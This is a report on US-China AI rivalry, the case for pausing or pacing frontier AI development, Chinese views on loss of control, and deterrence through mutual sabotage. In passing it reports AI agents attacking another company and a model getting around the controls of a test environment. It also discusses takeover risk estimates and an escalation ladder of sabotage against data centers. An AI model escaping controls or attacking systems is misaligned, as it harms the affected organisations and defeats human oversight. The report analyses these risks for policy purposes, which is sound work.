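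American policy moved in that direction in November 2026. Chinese developers had been relying on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centers outside China, and the outputs of American models. *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government and AI companies moved to block all three that month. The limits on renting matter because it had let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips without importing them.

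Parekh expects the American lead, now between three and six months, to grow to nine. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. These forecasts date from the first weeks of a new policy, and nobody has yet measured its effect on Chinese models.

Preventing China from copying American work would do more to preserve the American lead during a gradual slowdown than during a full stop. If the controls on copying worked perfectly and China could move at only 58% of the present American pace, American companies could slow to that pace indefinitely and keep their seven-month lead. If they slowed to half their present pace, the lead would last seven years. If they stopped completely, it would last only 12 months with or without the controls, because there would be no new American work to copy.

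Existing export controls are imperfect. Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 96,000 H100s, enough for a large frontier training run. Bessent also wants American companies to release more open-weight models to compete with Chinese ones. That would address Leavy's complaint, but Chinese developers could also download the models and learn from them.

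Export controls may also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, even though they give the United States the most time for a unilateral one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The News International that because Americans have linked chip controls to AI safety, China has become reluctant to discuss either.

### Would a lost lead be impossible to recover?

Brose's argument depends on recursive self-improvement, which is still only partial. It also combines two different ideas, one of which is that a given number of months could become more valuable as AI speeds up. On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, so a seven-month lead corresponds to tasks about 3.8 times as long. If the doubling time shrank to one month, the same lead would correspond to tasks 128 times as long.

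The second idea, that the follower could never catch up, does not follow from the first. A follower on the same path still reaches each level of capability seven months after the leader, and it can catch up if the leader stops to do safety work. The loss would be permanent only if the leader used its temporary advantage to stop the follower, perhaps by disabling its data centers.

An article in Lawfare makes a similar point about earlier arms races. Weapons have always spread quickly to countries able to build them, and software is easier to copy than hardware. The article therefore predicts a competition with no end, in which a temporary lead brings little benefit unless the leader uses it to permanently disable its rival.

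The past three years support Lawfare more than Brose, since Chinese developers gained ground in 2026 despite having much less compute. But they did so while they could study American models and rent American chips. A country that kept its best AI secret and used it to do research might be much harder to keep up with, so Brose could still be right about a later stage of AI development.

The risk of losing the lead to China affects when to slow down more than whether to. If a month's lead will matter far more once AI automates research, the United States has a reason to keep most of its lead until then. Safety researchers also want the extra time at that stage, because the risk of losing control is highest then.

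### Would second place mean defeat?

Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not shown how a lead in models becomes military dominance. A country with a better model still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers to produce drones, then move the equipment to a war. China might have a weaker model but use it in more factories and vehicles. Bauschard wants anyone who warns of a Chinese lead to say which capability they mean, how large the gap would be, and whether it would outlast the next model release.

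RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives another reason to care less about which country has the best model. Companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. They use the rest to serve customers, try different approaches and support a wider industry. RAND estimated that the United States had 77% of the world's AI compute and China 12%, so American companies could use AI far more widely even if Chinese models were just as good.

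Parrack calculates that with nine times China's compute and equally capable models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China spent half of its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for other uses (8.5 ÷ 0.5). An American slowdown in research would preserve that advantage, as long as companies kept buying chips and deploying the models they had.

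But running more copies of a model can't always make up for weaker capabilities. Nine copies of a model that cannot find a flaw in a power grid's software may be no defense against one that can. Bauschard concedes that China would gain a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor counter. Parrack also considers that China might pool its compute in one project while American compute remained split among competing companies and their customers. The ratio of national compute would then be a poor guide to which side had the stronger project.

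Doubts that a short lead would bring dominance apply to the United States as well as China. If a lead of a few months brings little power, the United States loses little by using that time for safety work, but it also gains less from export controls that protect the lead. It would be inconsistent for officials to call the lead trivial when someone proposes using it if they also justify efforts to extend it by calling it decisive.

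A large lead could even be dangerous, though that doesn't make being behind more attractive. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent.

### Would China build the dangerous system anyway?

A careless Chinese project could continue through an American pause, but it could also continue after an American victory unless the United States used its AI to stop it. China would otherwise build its own system some months later, and the world would face the risks of both. Anyone who argues for racing on these grounds therefore needs to explain what the United States would do to China after winning. If it would resort to sabotage or conquest, racing has another large drawback. If it would rely on an aligned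 American AI to protect everyone from a misaligned Chinese one, the argument depends on the American system being aligned, and haste makes that less likely.

The claim that American companies are more careful also needs evidence about both countries. The attacks of 2026 came from American models, but an accident at a Chinese company might have stayed secret. That possibility is worrying, but it isn't evidence that Chinese developers take more risks.

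There is better evidence that a model months behind the frontier can be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Models like this would remain available whether the United States paused or raced ahead.

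### Slowing down without losing the lead

Parrack suggests that pacing might slow the United States little or not at all. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 because of failed training runs, pauses and a canceled release, and it notified more than 100 organizations about its agents' behavior. A company that avoided such accidents might progress as fast as one that did not pace itself. This is plausible for small slowdowns, but it cannot be true of one long enough to give researchers an extra year, because such a slowdown is meant to delay more capable models.

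Ordinary safety rules would reduce America's lead much less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates usually ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%, so a tenfold advantage in compute would shrink to about 9.8-fold at worst. That is a good answer to people who cite China as a reason to oppose testing and transparency rules, but the estimate does not cover a pause.

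AI Futures Project proposes several ways to use the lead to slow down. The government could temporarily stop AI development by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. A milder version would require at least 70% for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Publication would discourage cheating, because a company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would give the results to its competitors. Another option would allow AI to assist AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. That rule would slow progress most if AI was greatly speeding up research, and would have little effect otherwise.

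The group illustrates what this might achieve with hypothetical figures. In its example, a full-speed transition from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Limits based on risk might reduce the risk to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. That reduction of 35 percentage points would be very large, but the remaining 40% would still be far above any risk that people accept in other industries.

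The group is confident that aggressive pacing would be right once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. The members disagree about whether to start pacing now. Waiting saves the lead for when it is most useful, but a government that has never practiced pacing might act too late, or officials might still be arguing about whether AI has reached that point when it is already past it.

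A temporary slowdown can also test whether China would follow. If the United States stopped for three months and China carried on, about four months of the American lead would remain, and American companies could speed up again. The test would be less useful if Chinese developers worked in secret, and its results would be hard to interpret, since a Chinese company that stopped announcing progress might be pausing, short of chips or preparing a surprise.

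### Does the objection apply to a joint pause?

Most advocates of a full pause want China to stop as well. Astral Codex Ten quotes Pause AI, one of the most radical campaign groups, as mainly seeking an international treaty that China would also have to sign. If the US and China both stop and each can check that the other has, neither gains on the other. The objection then depends on verification, which works well for large training runs but poorly for small-scale research.

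AI Futures Project estimates that the US could gain at most about a year by slowing its own AI development, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades. If alignment takes that long, the American lead is too short to matter much, whether the US keeps it or gives it up.

But the American lead also complicates a joint pause. If each country froze its models at their present level, China would stay about seven months behind for as long as the agreement lasted, so it would have little reason to sign. A common ceiling at the American level could let China catch up within a year or so, and American officials would have to explain why they gave up the lead.

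A common ceiling on AI capability would be easier for the United States to accept if RAND and Parrack are right that the main US advantage is in compute. The two countries could then have equally capable models while the United States ran many more copies. China would see this too, and might ask for more chips in return for signing. Finke expects the incentives to sign to depend heavily on how far ahead the leader is. A leader that is further ahead can tie the end of an agreement to real progress on safety, even if that progress is hard to verify, while one only slightly ahead will want terms it can check.

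## Does China share the concern, and what has been agreed?

A joint pause would need China's agreement, and American officials often say that China would refuse. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, quotes the remark and argues that the United States should ask China whether it would pause. Chinese authorities have warned about loss of control for years, in increasingly strong language, but they have not offered to slow down.

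### What Chinese authorities have said

Loss of control entered Chinese policy in September 2024, in an AI safety framework overseen by the country's internet regulator. Its drafters did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). An expanded version a year later added that a sudden leap in intelligence might precede these developments. It also made preventing loss of control a governing principle, which experts explained in a commentary on the regulator's website as protection against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat the expanded version as a guide to the thinking of China's technical experts and policy advisers. The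 country's leaders may not agree with all of it.

President Xi Jinping called for constant work to "forestall loss of control" of AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In the speech, published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he also called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of short analyses from Stanford University's DigiChina project.

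The strongest warning came in November, a few days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems might acquire aims that people never intended and put humanity's survival at risk. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the most forceful warning of its kind in such an authoritative publication. The essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers think it expresses only the journal's own view.

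Chinese regulators have also begun to write rules. In May 2026 they issued guidelines for AI agents, under which developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and final decisions rest with users. On November 3 the state planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). These measures cover how developers build and run AI but don't limit how capable it may become.

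Some prominent Chinese scientists go further. One is Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who helps lead China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. He signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a February 2026 interview with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, he argued for putting safety first. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published excerpts under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the paper's own. MIRI's memo is not a balanced sample of Chinese opinion, because the institute wants a worldwide halt and chose these statements to show that China might cooperate.

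The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to care, since an AI system causing chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders trust their control over Chinese companies and worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. If so, they might want limits on American AI without seeing much need for limits on their own.

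### What "loss of control" means in China

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has found many definitions of "loss of control" in Chinese usage, according to the Center for American Progress. American definitions also vary, from a system that exceeds its intended scope to one that nobody can ever stop, but they all concern whether people can direct an AI system. In China, the phrase can also refer to other things.

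Researchers at Tsinghua University looked for an established Chinese definition of loss of control in AI and found none. Their *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (Tsinghua CISS, 2025) starts from the everyday word *shikong*, which can mean that something stops working according to its rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. A power station's AI that makes a bad forecast is out of control in the first sense, even if an engineer can switch it off immediately.

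Chinese authorities use "loss of control" for dangers of very different sizes. The May guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, which makes it sound like an engineering fault. The safety frameworks describe an AI that seeks power, which is close to the American idea of a rogue system. Arcesati adds that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's theory journal the day before Xi's July speech suggested a still broader concern with preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI, which resembles the concern about gradual dependence on AI.

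Arcesati doubts that Xi's speech shows concern about misalignment as Western researchers understand it. One hint of such concern is that Xi distinguished "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, and "inherent" could refer to flaws in the models themselves. China Media Project (2025) is also skeptical of claims that Chinese and Western views are converging. The Chinese word in these documents, *anquan*, covers both safety and security, so a Chinese pledge on "AI safety" may be partly about protecting the state from its enemies.

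The difference would matter in an emergency. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, an American official might call this a loss of control and share the technical details, while a Chinese official might call it a cyberattack and want to know who ordered it. State Security Minister Chen Yixin already writes about American models in this way. In September he warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical information infrastructure.

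### Why many in China distrust a slowdown

Chinese state media reacted with hostility when Amodei called for pacing in September. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes several Chinese experts who think that the American companies asking for a slowdown and the American officials rejecting one both want to hold China back. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." A Foreign Ministry spokesman responded to the debate by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

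This suspicion has some basis. Amodei's plan asked for tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation by Chinese companies, and would have democracies slow down only as far as their lead allowed. To a Chinese reader, that looks like a plan for American companies to slow down while staying ahead. Xin Qiang of Fudan University raises the same objection in Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), saying that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages. He also faults Washington for neglecting long-term risks because of its rivalry with China, so he does not dismiss the danger.

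Some Chinese executives doubt that the danger applies to them yet. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worry American developers. Xu said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to get there. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". These ambitions are the opposite of a pause on recursive self-improvement, but a Chinese safety framework released in 2026 warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress.

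Xu's doubt already looks out of date. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the controls of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, and nobody can recall the model because it is open-weight.

China's support for open-weight models is the most concrete obstacle to a pause. In the July speech in which he warned about loss of control, Xi also encouraged open source and opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina that free models give China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Open-weight models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used a Chinese one to analyze the July attack by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the job.

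Schaefer nevertheless expects Chinese regulators to test models more before release and to tighten the rules on what companies may publish. Media reports also suggest that China might restrict foreign access to some open models. Arcesati cannot tell whether officials are worried about misaligned AI or about giving away valuable technology. Either concern would lead to the same restriction, but only concern about misalignment would make China more likely to accept limits on training.

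China's position may also depend on how far behind its leaders think it is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a pattern in which the Communist Party uses technology to promote growth when China seems vulnerable, and reasserts control when China seems strong. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group thinks that Chinese leaders gave model safety a low priority while their companies lagged, and began to take it more seriously as those companies approached the frontier. If this is right, American export controls that push China further behind will also make it less interested in restraint. However, the evidence for this pattern comes from rules on products and companies, and a government that tightens those rules might still refuse to stop training better models.

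### From Beijing to the White House

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The summit produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), but it brought AI closer to the center of US-China relations. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society attributes this to China's reaction to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently opened to a limited group of users. Chinese officials first treated the model's abilities as hype or a pretext for restrictions, then began to fear that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thinks this fear gave China a real reason to support a protocol on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis.

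Around the start of September, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers took as China's conditions for the next talks. The first was that the two sides separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The second was that the United States begin by showing that its rules bind its own companies, through investigations and outside audits. The post also raised the idea of "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, the closest Chinese state media came to proposing limits on models themselves.

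The Center for American Progress argued that the United States had mostly met the second condition, because state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and Illinois had passed a law requiring audits. That assessment was generous, since the audits do not begin until January 2028. The first condition is harder to meet. A model that finds thousands of software flaws is both a security threat and a commercial product. American officials defend chip controls as a security measure, while China complains that they are meant to hold it back.

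Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he urged AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments announced an agreement on AI as the visit ended. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) give the White House version. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the Chinese version.

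| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super intelligence", by agreement of both sides | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A communication channel |
| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |

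The two versions match on nearly everything except the name, which suggests that officials had settled the substance together. The name probably matters little, because the US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The missing definition matters more, because without one each government can decide whether an embarrassing accident at one of its own companies is serious enough to mention.

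Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, soon wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That condition would clearly rule out a binding pause with international inspectors.

### Different accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. That day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day, Trump said the two leaders had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", without saying what they were.

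Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first rule would require human involvement when a small drone chooses its target, while the second might not. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

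The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal, not as something Trump accepted, and does not mention guardrails or the military use of AI.

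Bessent may have been right despite the omission. Xi publicly agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, so a broader military rule is a plausible next step. But if China does not acknowledge the rule, the United States will find it hard to complain about a violation. Even if both countries followed the rule, it would cover only part of the problem, because loss of control can begin in a company's laboratory, and keeping a human in charge of missile launches would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

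The United States and China kept competing around the time of the meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither AsiaOne's nor Xinhua's report on Shenzhen mentions a November round of the new dialogue. Trump and Xi should meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

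### How much of the think tank's list came true?

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five results the two countries could aim for. It thought shared self-interest could make up for the lack of trust, but it did not expect a treaty. The table compares its proposals with what the governments had announced by early December.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Met on paper, through the incident channel |
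| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require pacing | Not met |
| A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | Partly met, through a dialogue on risks and benefits with a November date |
| A joint declaration that both sides should publish alignment and control research | Not met |
| A joint presidential statement on misalignment, loss of control and possible pacing | Not met, though both leaders spoke about AI risks separately |

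The governments adopted the proposals that required the least of them. A hotline and a dialogue don't oblige anyone to slow down, whereas an agreed definition of a threat would have created pressure to act when one appeared. The dialogue is also a weak substitute for the proposed working group, in which scientists, companies and safety groups were to compare how each country tests and restricts its models.

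The proposal on research would have been useful even if China did not reciprocate. The Center for American Progress points out that Chinese developers who adopted American safety methods would be less likely to lose control of their own models, which would make Americans safer too. The Center would limit publication to research on alignment and control, to avoid giving away other technology. That boundary may be hard to draw, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

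### Paris and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to go further. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

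Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. China's stated position is more favorable to such a framework than America's. In 2023 its Foreign Ministry supported discussions on an international AI institution within the UN framework, and its UN ambassador wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Kratsios, by contrast, rejects what he calls "a globalist scheme of control".

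China has its own reasons to prefer the UN, where it can present itself as the champion of developing countries. It has also founded a rival body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which works on AI development and governance. Supporting a future institution commits a country to little while nobody knows what it could forbid. Guterres's request could therefore be a useful test of China's support, if the negotiators get as far as discussing inspections of Chinese data centers.

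### Would China pause?

The evidence doesn't show that China would never take part in a pause. China has agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for incidents, and state media have mentioned joint testing and possible regulation. Neither government's account of the 2026 meetings indicates that one side proposed a pause and the other refused. Bessent's claim about China and Ma's claim that no American company would really slow down are both predictions.

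There is even less evidence that China would agree. The Chinese statements are mostly about laws, monitoring and human control, which a government can support while its companies build more capable models as fast as they can. In his speech, Xi promised both safety and rapid development. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the prevailing view among Chinese policymakers is that AI is a powerful technology they can govern. That view gives them a reason to regulate AI but little reason to stop it.

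Each government blames the other for the race. They would do this in a trust dilemma, but also if they were determined to win and wanted to avoid blame. Only actions that require a sacrifice can show which explanation is right. For example, China could hold back a powerful open-weight model on safety grounds and lose some of the foreign influence such models bring. The United States could offer a limit on training without asking for new chip controls in return, which would remove the main reason for Chinese experts to see a slowdown as containment.

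The two governments still have to decide what their incident channel is for, and that decision offers an easier way to find out whether they would accept inspections. If they agreed to report every case in which a model broke out of a test and reached outside systems, each would have to tell its rival about failures at its own companies. A government that will not disclose those failures is unlikely to let foreign inspectors into its data centers.

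## Could deterrence or a national project replace a pause?

Two security strategies would deal with rival AI projects without asking anyone to pause. In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. In a national project, a government tries to build superintelligence before its rivals do, perhaps planning to slow down once it is safely ahead. Supporters of both strategies doubt that rivals would keep a promise to stop.

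### How deterrence by sabotage would work

Hendrycks and colleagues named MAIM after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which no nuclear power can attack another without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state acts earlier, disabling its rival's project before the rival can finish it. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter fully automated recursive self-improvement.

A state would begin by spying. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. If the spies found a threatening project, the state could climb an escalation ladder:

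1. Covert sabotage: steal the model's weights, blackmail insiders into tampering with its training data, or make its chips fail more often.
2. Overt sabotage: delete code, or openly disable a data center's cooling or power supply with a cyberattack.
3. Physical attack: strike the data center or its power plant.
4. Broader hostilities: attack many data centers, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

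The model for the first step is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. Training runs often go wrong even when nobody interferes, so engineers might not realize that someone had attacked one.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that MAIM already describes the situation between the superpowers. Rivals have reason to stop a project whether they expect it to escape control or to succeed, and large data centers are easy to attack. Nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders. A government should therefore expect rivals to stop its project before it is finished. On this view, deterrence requires only that governments recognize they are all vulnerable,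 so it can work without a treaty.

They still want states to maintain the standoff deliberately. Each state should explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Companies should build data centers far from cities, and states should agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in 1972. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

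### The case against a voluntary moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. Under many proposals, developers would stop when a model became good at hacking or at operating by itself, which is also when it would become useful as a weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues add that states would ignore a treaty they could not verify, and would eventually break any treaty that nobody was willing to use force to uphold.

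The first argument is persuasive about hacking. It applies less well to loss of control, because no military wants a weapon it cannot control. Still, a state cannot easily acquire the useful capabilities without some of the danger. The second argument is sound, but many supporters of a pause already accept it. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty includes inspections and allows military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort.

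### Can a rival see the red line?

Deterrence requires each side to know roughly what would provoke the other. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests MAIM against seven standard conditions for deterrence and considers its main weakness to be the lack of a clear, observable red line. A state could approach fully automated research in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. For example, Claude took on much more of Anthropic's research between February and August 2026, but a rival would have struggled to identify the month in which sabotage became justified.

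A line at full automation might also come too late. Abecassis notes that some people expect the final acceleration to be too fast for a rival to identify it and respond. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that most projections allow months or years, plenty of time for sabotage. They add that if the acceleration is faster than that, inspections could support an earlier line.

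Rivals have to agree to inspections, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see without inspections. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would be closer to blackmail.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), political scientist Jason Ross Arnold explains why he doubts that spies could track rivals' AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Satellites and customs records can reveal chips and data centers, but not a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and spying on a rival's progress is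 hard to distinguish from stealing its technology.

Arnold worries that countries could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough. Each side would know that the other could make these mistakes, and might attack first for fear of being attacked.

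Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals still seem reluctant to test the limit.

This example also counts against MAIM. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar warning in the 2018 US nuclear posture review as a reason for China not to attack American AI projects. If vague nuclear threats protect American infrastructure, they may also protect American data centers, in which case China's threat to sabotage them is not very credible. The example is also a poor match for gradual progress, because taking down a power grid is a single event that everyone would notice, whereas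 AI research becomes automated one task at a time.

### Would sabotage work?

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay an AI project without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice damage and return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He acknowledges that this is a small sample. The exercises also can't test whether a real attack would work.

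A delay may be too small a penalty to deter a state that believes its survival depends on winning. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, make the related point that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well ignore the threat and try.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. That state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it fortified its data centers and rejected inspections, its rivals would also learn how determined it was.

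The covert attacks at the bottom of the ladder are the least likely to start a war because the victim may mistake them for ordinary faults. For the same reason, they may fail as warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked, since expecting a project to fail is enough to discourage it. That is true of deterrence, but they also want early attacks to communicate growing alarm, which an attack cannot do if the victim's engineers blame a faulty chip.

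In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favor deterrence over racing, but they warn that if AGI projects became well protected against hackers and other saboteurs, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument by splitting it into three steps:

| Step | Delaney's estimate, if the earlier steps happen |
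|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. By his definition, however, the first two steps are enough to cause that delay, and their combined probability is 42%. The 17-point difference is the chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney's estimates are personal judgments, but they imply a 40% chance that a serious attack would lead to a confrontation in which neither side had yielded.

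### Does MAIM add to the risk of war?

Wildeford and Delaney think a missile strike on an American data center could lead to a much larger war. Governments see training AI as normal and bombing another country's companies as outrageous, so the victim would probably feel entitled to retaliate. The RAND analysts call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotaging a bid for total dominance is self-defense, because the bid itself is coercive. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it saw no other way to avoid subjugation. Clear escalation ladders and inspections would at least give it options short of war.

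This reply is reasonable if the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but less convincing if it is a negotiated slowdown, which would give states less reason to attack. The reply also assumes that states would attack anyway. Abecassis asks why, if so, nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Covert attacks may have escaped public notice, so their apparent absence is only weak evidence against MAIM.

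### A rival to a pause, or a way to enforce one?

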